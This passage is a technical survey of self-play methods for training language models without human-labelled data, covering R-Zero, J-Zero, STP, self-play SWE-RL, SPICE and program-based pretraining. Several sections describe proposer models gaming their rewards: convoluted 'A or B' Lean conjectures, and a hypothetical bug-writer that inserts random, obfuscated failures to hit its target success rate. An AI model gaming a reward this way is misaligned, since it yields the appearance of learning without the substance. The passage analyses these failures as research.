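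Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model started to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. They suspect that training only on self-written material makes a model lose variety or amplifies its biases. The comparison shows that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, but a small model may tolerate fewer errors. A better test would be to correct the labels, keep the same problems and see whether the decline still happened.

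R-Zero did worse when one model played both roles with shared weights, as in Absolute Zero. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Its labels were less accurate in every round than those produced with separate models, at 32.6% in the third. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero can share weights because its labels come from running Python rather than from a vote among the model's own answers, so overconfidence doesn't affect them.

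### Training on labelled data afterwards

R-Zero can also prepare a model for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues took the model after each round and trained it further on mathematics problems with human-supplied answers. The best result was 2.35 points higher than that of the base model trained on the same labelled data. The errors the model had learned from its own votes evidently did not stop it from learning from correct answers. But the R-Zero model had more training in total, which may explain some of the gain.

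### Repeated problems in different words

The repetition penalty has two gaps, which lead to what *R-Diverse* (2026) calls a "diversity illusion". BLEU compares problems only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old problems in a later round without being penalized. BLEU also compares only wording, so it can miss problems that require the same reasoning. "How many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24?" and "How far does a cyclist get in 24 hours at 17 km/h?" share few phrases, but both require calculating 17 × 24. *R-Diverse* extends the penalty to a memory of problems from earlier rounds and measures variety by the skills a problem requires. Across ten benchmarks, its models kept improving for more rounds than models trained with earlier self-play methods.

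Yu and colleagues found that models write requests with little variety when given no examples. They had several models write 1,000 requests each and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, both higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2. A pool of 175 human-written example instructions from an older dataset scored 20.0, and when the prompts drew on that whole pool, the new requests scored 29.1. Adding a few human examples therefore increased variety more than using a much stronger model did, at least among models that had not been trained to write problems.

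Variety alone isn't enough, since a new kind of problem may be useless to the Solver. In a position paper, Liu, Qi, Du and He (2026) argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if the self-written data provides "learnable information gain", meaning that it contains something the model doesn't yet know but can learn. R-Zero's 50% target measures this only roughly, and does so poorly when the Solver's votes split because a problem is ambiguous or the Solver is guessing.

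The Absolute Zero experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest that stability requires both a filter that keeps invalid tasks out of the training data and a reward tied to the correct answer, though the filter mattered more. R-Zero uses the Solver's votes for both. The votes can reject a problem with scattered answers, but they can't establish that a problem has exactly one answer, which was the purpose of Pu and colleagues' filter. That would explain why R-Zero works for a few rounds and then declines, although these papers don't report the same two-way test on R-Zero's mathematics problems.

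### G-Zero: hints in place of votes

Votes can't grade advice, essays or most conversation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, a team with the same lead author as R-Zero, replaced the vote with hints. A Proposer writes a request together with a short hint on how to answer it well. The Generator, which plays the Solver's part, answers the request without the hint. The reward measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the Generator sees the hint:

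$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid q, h)}$$

Here q is the request, h is the hint, a is the answer written without the hint, and T is its length in tokens. P is the probability that the Generator assigns to the whole answer. If the hint adds no new information for the Generator, δ is close to zero. The Proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and for repetition. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer the hinted answer to the original when given only the request.

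The Proposer is rewarded for a high δ, but the Generator trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Huang, Liu and colleagues explain that a very high δ may mean the hint revealed the answer, and that answers very unlike the Generator's own make training unstable. The filter made little difference in their tests. The average score after one round was 35.0 with the filter and 34.7 without it, compared with 34.0 before training.

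The bigger weakness is that δ measures change, whether or not the change is an improvement. A hint that says "ignore the carry" would also make 408 a less likely answer to 17 × 24. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that some round of training gets close to the best possible policy, but the bound includes a term for pairs in which the hinted answer is worse. The proof does not establish how large that term is.

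The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven measures come from a single instruction-following test. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended answers, Llama improved from 24.1% to 27.9% but Qwen fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Qwen's clearest gain was on AIME 2025, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although mathematics made up less than a tenth of its training pairs. Huang, Liu and colleagues think Qwen learned logical depth from advice and writing tasks. But the first 100 pairs produced over 40% of the mathematics gain, which looks more like the model using behaviour it had already learned, as Qwen models do after training on random rewards.

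### J-Zero: training the judge as well

J-Zero brings back a judge and trains it alongside the other two models. The higher the Judge scores the Solver's answers, the more reward the Solver gets and the less the Challenger gets. Chu and colleagues select the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most, rather than setting a 50% target, because GRPO's training signal comes from differences between scores on the same task.

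A judge trained on its own scores would only reinforce its own biases, so Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers whose ranking they infer from how the models produced them. In some pairs, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In others, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

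To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time in the first three, so the Judge was being trained on the wrong order for most of these pairs. From the fourth round, Claude preferred the assembled answers more than half the time, and later 70 to 80%.

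With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The table shows average scores on benchmarks with checkable answers and on open-ended benchmarks. The frozen-Judge version is J-Zero with the Judge's weights fixed.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
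| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen-Judge row matters most for interpreting these results. The Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. With the Judge frozen, J-Zero still beat R-Zero and achieved about 80% of its full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. J-Zero is therefore "zero data" only if one ignores the data used to train its Judge beforehand, and R-Zero and G-Zero had no such help. Training the Judge did add 4.4 points on open-ended tasks, and the frozen version levelled off after about three rounds.

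Two-thirds of the open-ended gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. The score on the harder Arena-Hard tasks stayed below 5. Results on these benchmarks also depend heavily on the set-up. For Qwen3-8B-Base on AlpacaEval, Huang, Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero lowered the score from 8.9 to 8.0, while Chu and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the score from 12.9 to 18.4.

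The Judge seems to remain reliable over ten rounds. Chu and colleagues report that it improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, and that both kinds of score kept rising. But other language models grade the open-ended benchmarks, and they may share the Judge's weaknesses. Yu and colleagues tested nine language models and reward models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without grading criteria, the models picked the better response in 36% to 54% of cases, which is roughly chance. Written criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. J-Zero's Judge was not among the nine, but it gives a single score without written criteria. If a Solver learned to raise that score with longer or more confident answers, it might also get higher scores from the models that grade the benchmarks.

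## Self-posed tasks checked by proof assistants, test suites and documents

R-Zero's labels got worse because nothing outside the model could correct them. Other methods keep the self-posed tasks but check the answers with a proof assistant, a test suite or a written document. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal available. That doesn't mean self-play will go furthest in formal proof, because a reliable check can show that an answer is correct but not that the question was worth asking. In long runs, the quality of the questions matters a great deal.

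### STP: conjectures the model can barely prove

In Lean, a proof assistant, people write both the theorem and its proof as code. The standard way to train a model on Lean is expert iteration: sample many proofs, fine-tune on the ones Lean accepts, and repeat. This is much like STaR with Lean as the filter. Both stall because nearly all the model's attempts fail once it has solved the easy problems. In one experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved theorems succeeded.

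*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) fills this gap with theorems the model writes itself. The model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it gets a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof, then writes a related statement. For example, it started from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 and produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new statement is harder, but a similar technique proves it. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each theorem in the dataset that it hasn't proved yet.

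The conjecturer trains only on conjectures that the prover can barely prove, with Lean accepting between one and eight of its 32 proofs. The proof must also use the lemma, which keeps the conjecture related to its source. Dong and Ma then drop the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, since a long statement with a short proof is probably just complicated. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved theorems, to keep the conjectures from narrowing to one topic.

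STP's Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. By the end, the model had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements, compared with the previous best of 13.2%. Self-play doesn't account for the whole gain, because the earlier result came from a different model, but STP also improved faster than expert iteration from the same starting model. The 28.5% is also better than it looks because some of the statements can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because an assumption was missing. They estimate that the best possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%.

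The gains on separate tests were smaller. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP proved 65.0% of the high-school problems in miniF2F, compared with 54.9% for the version of the same starting model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. On college-level problems, STP scored 23.9% and DeepSeek's version scored 22.0%.

Lean cannot filter out statements that are true but uninteresting. One of STP's conjectures was that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the theorem is correct but strangely weak. Dong and Ma suggest that it might still help the model connect algebra with number theory. More generally, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are diverse.

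### AlphaProof: variants of one hard problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses self-posed problems more selectively, and its main training didn't depend on them. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the November 2025 paper in *Nature*, the system trained on 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. Humans wrote the source problems, and translating them let the model practise with Lean checking its work.

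When AlphaProof meets a problem it can't solve, it generates a new training set of variations on that problem, some of them simpler, according to *DeepMind’s latest*, a news report on the *Nature* paper. Rute (2024), relaying an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, explains that the system might try to prove the statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. AlphaProof can solve some of these variants, and the weights it learns from them may let it solve the original as well.

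DeepMind calls this stage test-time reinforcement learning, the same name that Zuo and colleagues gave to their majority-vote method. Both methods update the model's weights on the problem at hand, but they otherwise have little in common. In AlphaProof, Lean checks every proof, so an error isn't rewarded for being common, as it can be under majority voting.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equates with a silver medal. Because the result combines two systems and two kinds of training, it can't be used to measure how much the variants contributed. Lean also can't be used to check whether a variant is related to what makes the original problem hard. For example, proving a statement for even numbers may need a trick that fails for odd ones.

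### Two hundred rounds with a Guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of variants to a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems at once, for 200 rounds. The starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had already had extensive reinforcement learning on Lean. In each round, the Solver made eight attempts at every problem. For each problem still unsolved, the Conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one, and the Solver attempted that too.

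A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new problem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the share of the Solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

The Guide is there to keep the Conjecturer from degenerating. In a run without it, more than 80% of the Conjecturer's problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", often long and convoluted. Proving A is enough to prove "A or B", so a conjecturer can add alternatives without adding any useful mathematics. Lean accepted the proofs, and the success rate looked right for training, but the problems did little to help with the real targets. The Conjecturer also degenerated when Bailey and colleagues kept the Guide but stopped showing it the unsolved problems.

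With the Guide, the 7B model eventually solved more of the 3,323 problems than DeepSeek's 671B version did in four attempts at each. However, the 7B model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes along the way, and its score counts every problem it solved at any point. The comparison shows that long practice on a fixed set of problems can make up for a large difference in size on that set, but it doesn't show that the 7B model is the better prover.

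The Solver's success rate rose steadily during the run. To estimate where it would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved so far. The estimated ceiling for self-play was 7% higher than the ceiling for their best run of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, and self-play passed that lower ceiling in under 80 rounds. The gains lasted far longer than R-Zero's, but the fitted curve suggests they would eventually stop. STP's run had fewer rounds but generated more tokens, 51.3 billion compared with just over 6 billion here.

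The Guide's standards also came from people. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems, identified their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The Guide's weights stayed fixed apart from an initial round of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which taught it the output format.

### Self-play SWE-RL: inserting bugs and repairing them

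Test suites are a weaker check than Lean because they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, but real code repositories offer much richer material, including years of design decisions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a project led from Meta, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to insert bugs into such repositories and then repair them.

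Suppose a calendar library rejects 30 February, and one of its tests confirms this. In its first role, the model explores the repository, works out how to run the tests, and deletes the code that rejects impossible dates. It then deletes the test that would have exposed the bug. In its second role, it receives the damaged library and, in place of a written bug report, the deleted test. It must then change the code so that the test passes again.

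Before the repair begins, a program checks that the bug is genuine. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail after the bug is added. Weakening the tests must hide at least some of the failures. Every file that the bug changes must contribute to a failure, which the program checks by restoring the files one at a time. The system also erases the version history so that the solver can't look up the original code.

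The reward for inserting a bug follows Absolute Zero's. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the model gets eight attempts at each bug, it does best by aiming for bugs it can repair about 20% of the time. Some failed repairs become new tasks because a half-fixed program contains the kind of mistake real programmers make.

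No human writes the bugs or the bug reports, but every bug has a known solution, the code that people originally wrote. The test files also have to come from the original repository. "Without human-labelled data" therefore means something different here than in R-Zero, where the model had to produce both the question and the answer.

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They also trained a second copy on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and the matching tests. The self-play model scored higher than this copy on both benchmarks throughout training, which is striking because the benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language and only the second copy had trained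 on such descriptions. The lead was smaller than the gains over the starting model, and measurement noise on SWE-bench Verified is around two points, so the lead's consistency is more convincing than its size at any one moment.

The design of the reward mattered surprisingly little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, regardless of difficulty, the results were almost as good, much as Absolute Zero kept most of its gain without training the proposer. The instructions mattered more. A model told only to insert bugs made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Two ideas from the researchers helped. The model did better when told to remove large pieces of code, and best when it could also undo past changes from the version history.

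The run used 512 GPUs for 150 training steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens. The scores were still improving, but 150 steps may be too few to show a plateau. In the Absolute Zero experiments by Pu and colleagues, learning stopped only after about 440 steps, though those steps were much smaller.

### What a clever bug-writer could do

In their appendix, Wei and colleagues explain why they don't expect such a run to improve forever. In chess, both players are trying to win, so exploiting the rules fully makes for better chess. But a proposer that writes bugs only needs the solver to fail at the right rate. It could insert code that fails at random 80% of the time, then scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody could find it. The solver would succeed 20% of the time, the proposer would get close to its maximum reward, and neither would learn anything. Requiring the tests to give the same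 result each time wouldn't help much, because the "random" failure could depend on the exact text of the solver's code.

A more mundane strategy is to make one kind of task longer and longer. A proposer could go from 17 × 24 to three-digit numbers, then ten-digit numbers, and always find a length at which the solver succeeds at the desired rate. The tests would be correct and the difficulty ideal, but the solver would practice only multiplication. Wei and colleagues call this the "tunnel-vision" challenger. The long "A or B" theorems in the Lean experiments look like a real example of a similar problem.

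They advise basing the tasks on large and varied collections of real code, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping its training before it discovers its best strategy. Self-play is useful as long as the proposer doesn't get too good at it. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most existing theory of self-play covers games between opponents. In theorem proving, a conjecturer and a prover are supposed to cooperate, so the guarantees from games don't simply carry over.

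*Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments* describes a system in which the model writes entire executable environments and then solves them. The system does not depend on existing repositories, but it also seems to give the proposer more of the freedom that Wei and colleagues worry about.

### SPICE: a text that only the proposer sees

Wei and colleagues also argue that a person who interacted only with a Python interpreter, as the model does in Absolute Zero, could master Python but couldn't discover the knowledge contained in real software. The same argument applies to facts about the world, for which documents are the obvious source.

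In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a document and writes a question based on it, and the Reasoner answers without seeing the document. The label comes from this difference in what the two roles know, called information asymmetry. Suppose a warehouse record lists 17 crates of 24 bottles and gives a total of 408. The Challenger asks how many bottles there are and copies the answer from the record. R-Zero's vote could settle on 308, but SPICE takes the label from the document, so only attempts that answer 408 are rewarded.

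Training can therefore reward the document's answer even when a confident majority of the Reasoner's attempts disagree with it. But it can't teach the Reasoner an answer that it never produces, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. The method is better suited to teaching reasoning than facts, since a question about an obscure date is useless for training unless the Reasoner sometimes recalls the date or works it out.

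Liu and colleagues report gains of 8.9% on mathematics benchmarks and 9.8% on general reasoning across several model families, and say the documents are key to sustaining the improvement. *WIST* replaces the fixed collection of documents with pages from the open web. It improved all four models tested, usually by more than self-play with a fixed collection or no documents.

### Dr. Zero: a search engine for both roles

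In *SPICE*, the solver has to answer without the text. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both roles a search engine covering English Wikipedia so that the solver can learn to find the answer. The proposer starts from a passage, searches for related ones, and writes a question that may take several searches to answer. The solver then has to find those passages through its own searches.

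The solver attempts each question five times. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when exactly one attempt matches its answer, and zero when none or all of them do. It also gets a small reward for correct formatting. Searching is slow, so Yue and colleagues reduced the number of attempts. Standard GRPO would compare several questions written from the same starting passage. Their method has the proposer write only one question per passage and compares it with others that need the same number of searches. This takes 6 rollouts instead of 20.

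The table shows the percentage of questions answered exactly right, averaged over three benchmarks that need one search and four that need several. Search-R1 is a search agent trained on human-written questions and answers, and the R-Zero version has a search tool added.

| Starting model | Method | One search | Several searches | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | R-Zero with search | 42.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
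| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Search-R1 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dr. Zero | 46.7 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | 46.9 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dr. Zero | 47.7 | 29.3 | 37.2 |

Dr. Zero roughly matches training on human questions overall, because its better results on simple questions offset its worse results on complex ones. Its advantage over R-Zero is mostly on complex questions. Yue and colleagues found that existing data-free proposers tended to write simple questions, which give a solver little practice at combining several searches.

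Most of the improvement came in the first 50 or so training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing. Over three rounds, the 3B model's average went from 30.4 to 31.9 to 32.6, while the 7B model's went from 36.6 to 37.2 and then down to 36.0. The 7B figures in the table come from the second round, the best of the three, so they slightly overstate the gains. Yue and colleagues trace some of the instability to a technical fault that split text into tokens inconsistently between search steps, which affected the 7B model more often. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about the limits of documents as a source of labels.

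A document can also be wrong, or the proposer can misread it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces incorrect and ambiguous answers but doesn't eliminate them. If the warehouse record misprints the total as 418, a solver that can't see the record will rarely give that answer, and the proposer earns no reward for difficulty if the solver never gives it. This protection is weaker when the proposer and solver share a search engine, because the solver may find the same faulty page, copy 418 from it and be marked correct.

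## Self-play pretraining without human text

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE all start from models pretrained on human text. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* starts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had also tuned to follow instructions. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started with two small networks with random weights, as in AlphaZero. They had one network write programs while the other learned to predict what the programs printed. They then measured how well the second network could predict human text, photographs, speech and DNA.

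### Programs as a source of data

A universal Turing machine can run any program, so in principle it can print any sequence that a computer can produce. Cowsik and colleagues used one with a tiny language modelled on Brainfuck, which has eight single-character instructions. The machine has a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 and starting at 0. This program prints the odd numbers:

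```
+[.++]
```

In the program `+[.++]`, the first plus sign raises the current cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat the instructions inside them until the cell is 0. On each pass, the full stop prints the cell's value and the two plus signs add 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 255 the cell wraps round to 1, so it never reaches 0, and the machine stops the program at a fixed limit. The comma reads a random number, so the program `+[,.]` prints random numbers until it reads a 0.

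The machine ignores unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions runs. Unlike Absolute Zero, this system therefore needs no filter for broken programs. It also needs no separate answer check, because the correct answer is the next number the program prints.

The idea of learning from all possible programs comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every program as a possible explanation of the data and gives short programs more weight. In the version in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), the weight of a sequence x is

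$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The sum covers every program p that prints x on the machine U, and l(p) is the program's length in bits. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 3, 5, 7. A program that keeps adding 2 fits these numbers, and so does one that prints them and then switches to 100. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight, so the prediction is 9. No computer can compute the full sum, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which.

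Two earlier projects tried to get neural networks to approximate this ideal. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on the output of a universal machine. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) fed random noise through random programs, then fed the results through more random programs to enrich them. Cowsik and colleagues added a network that learns which programs are worth running.

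### How the two networks train

The generator writes programs and the learner predicts their output. Both are transformers of the same size, with separate weights. In each round, the generator writes about a thousand new programs and the machine runs them. The learner then takes one training step to predict each byte of output from the bytes before it. This is the ordinary pretraining objective, with program output in place of text. Each round also includes some older programs and small mutations of earlier ones.

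The generator learns by reinforcement learning. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for sequences that were hard to predict, but then it could just print random bytes, as `+[,.]` does. This resembles the loophole that worried Wei and colleagues, in which a bug-writer makes code fail at random. The reward they chose instead depends on what the learner has recently been able to learn:

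$$r = \Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \big\rangle\Big|$$

Here y is the program's output, and L is the learner's loss, or prediction error, on it. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_half is its weights from halfway through training so far (at round 1,000, the weights from round 500). P rescales each weight as the training algorithm does. The expression estimates how much the loss on y would change if the weights kept moving in the direction they have moved since the halfway point.

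Sequences the learner has already mastered get a reward close to zero because there is almost nothing left to gain. Random bytes should also get little reward, because learning to predict other sequences doesn't help predict them. The highest rewards go to sequences that the learner hasn't mastered but that involve patterns it is already learning.

The absolute value complicates this explanation because it gives a sequence the same reward whether continued movement would make the learner better or worse on it. Cowsik and colleagues kept the absolute value because it helped in most tests, though a version without it did slightly better on text and C code.

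Training also penalises the generator for drifting from a uniformly random choice of instructions. Under random choice, each extra instruction makes a particular program 19 times less likely, so this starting point favours short programs, much as Solomonoff's weights do.

### Predicting data the learner never trained on

The largest learner had 24.4 million weights, nearly 300 times fewer than the 7B models used with Absolute Zero. Training ran for up to 34.36 billion bytes. That is about 5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for the largest learner, excluding the generator, at the usual estimate of six per weight per byte.

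Cowsik and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits, and each one-bit reduction halves the effective number of options. The table shows results for learners with one million weights. In the "shuffled rewards" version, each program received the reward of another program chosen at random.

| Test data | Random programs | Self-play, shuffled rewards | Self-play |
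|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Classical melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play beat random programs on every kind of natural data, even though both used the same programming language. On web text, it reduced the learner's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 215 equally likely bytes to about 40. The last row, random bytes, is a check, since nothing can predict them.

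The shuffled rewards carry no information about which programs help the learner, yet they still produced about three-quarters of the improvement on text, though only a little over a third on photographs. The unshuffled reward clearly adds something, but another part of the system must account for much of the gain. One candidate is the archive from which the system draws programs to mutate. It is designed to keep long programs and deeply nested loops, which the random-program baseline rarely produces.

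A separate test gives better evidence that the generator improves. Cowsik and colleagues collected programs from successive versions of the generator and trained new learners on each collection. Learners trained on programs from later in the run did better on text, audio and images.

### What the loss does and doesn't show

A loss of 5.34 bits on web text is very poor for a language model. Large models trained on text typically reach less than 1 bit per byte. Even a table of English character frequencies gets below 5 bits, though the self-play learner has to infer those frequencies from the passage itself. The larger self-play models do better, but their loss would have to fall much further before they could write a sentence.

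The lower losses on other data can also come from simple regularities. The DNA file uses eight symbols, the upper- and lower-case versions of the four bases, so a predictor that gives them equal probability needs 3 bits per symbol. The cases come in long runs, so a predictor that also uses the previous symbol's case needs only a little over 2 bits. A score of 2.29 therefore doesn't require any knowledge of genetics. In the melodies, one byte value means "hold the previous note", and repeating that byte is often the right prediction.

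Cowsik and colleagues put more emphasis on how steadily the loss falls as compute grows. For each dataset, they fitted the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches, and α determines how quickly it gets there. On text α is 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about 25% of the remaining gap to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which means a reduction of 10 to 20%. Self-play also had the higher exponent on images and speech, but it had the lower one on C code (0.116 against 0.17) and formal mathematics (0.129 against 0.17).

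These exponents don't mean that self-play is a faster way to learn about text, because each curve has its own floor. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure includes patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occur in many kinds of data. Contingent information covers facts about a particular world, such as which words English uses. With the constants renamed, their formula for the loss is

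$$L = L_{\min} + \frac{a}{N^{s}} + \frac{b}{D_c^{\,t}} + \frac{c}{D_u^{\,u}}$$

Here N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure. L_min is the loss that would remain if all three were unlimited, and the lowercase letters are positive constants. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the D_c term stays fixed and keeps the lowest reachable loss above L_min.

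Cowsik and colleagues cautiously infer from the similar exponents that universal structure may account for an important part of what ordinary pretraining teaches. This is possible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the published exponents come from other models, data formats and ranges of compute, and because a learner that starts with no knowledge can improve quickly by picking up easy regularities. That would fit the result for DNA, which has by far the steepest self-play curve, with an exponent of 0.435 compared with 0.01 to 0.06 in the literature.

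Human design also still has an advantage on text. Cowsik and colleagues trained other models on strings from random grammars, which are small sets of rules for building nested phrases. These models did better than the self-play models on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech.

### Learning from examples

In-context learning, the ability to infer a rule from examples in the input without any change to the weights, is stronger evidence of general ability. In one task, the input contains groups of numbers such as 17, 24, 41 and 5, 9, 14, with a 0 before each group. It then ends with 30, 12, and the model has to continue with 42, with no instruction that the task is addition.

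With enough examples, the learner reached almost 100% on reversing a string, looking up values in a list of pairs, and tracking a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed). It also learned to add two numbers and to find the largest or smallest of several. On addition, it first copied numbers it had seen, then its predictions became less certain. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and by eight examples the upper half too. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of learning from examples, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up values in pairs.

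These small, exact tasks are the kind that short programs perform, so they suit the training data well. They still show that the learner can do more than recognise which bytes are common.

The generator's programs also became more mathematical. Cowsik and colleagues found that by round 512 it had produced programs that printed Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27, and quadratic and cubic sequences, all wrapping round at 256. Among 164 million random programs, they found none of these, only arithmetic sequences such as the odd numbers. They say they haven't tested whether these sequences are what helps the learner predict natural data.

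### A head start for ordinary pretraining

Cowsik and colleagues also tested whether self-play prepares a model to learn from natural data, which they don't propose to replace. After self-play, they trained the 24.4-million-weight learner on text, images or audio and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. The prepared model needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish learning instead of 496 million, and 421 million bytes of images instead of 588 million. It stayed ahead throughout training, but its lead had narrowed considerably by the end.

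This comparison leaves out the self-play stage, which processed up to 34 billion bytes to save fewer than 200 million in each later run. Cowsik and colleagues reply that one prepared model can start many runs, but it would take about 200 runs like these to save as many bytes as self-play processed. The method makes more sense where natural data is scarce but compute is plentiful.

### Limits and early reactions

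All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, and Cowsik and colleagues say larger ones may need a more expressive programming language. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, co-author Yoav Levine calls the work a proof of concept but also claims "we disproved this fundamental assumption", meaning the belief that a model needs enormous amounts of real-world data before it can learn anything useful. That claim is too strong if "useful" means what people want from a language model. The basic finding isn't entirely new, since Cowsik and colleagues credit Bloem with showing that training on random computation improves prediction of unseen real data. Few outside researchers have assessed the work so far, and Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) relies on a statement from Tel Aviv University and quotes no independent researcher.

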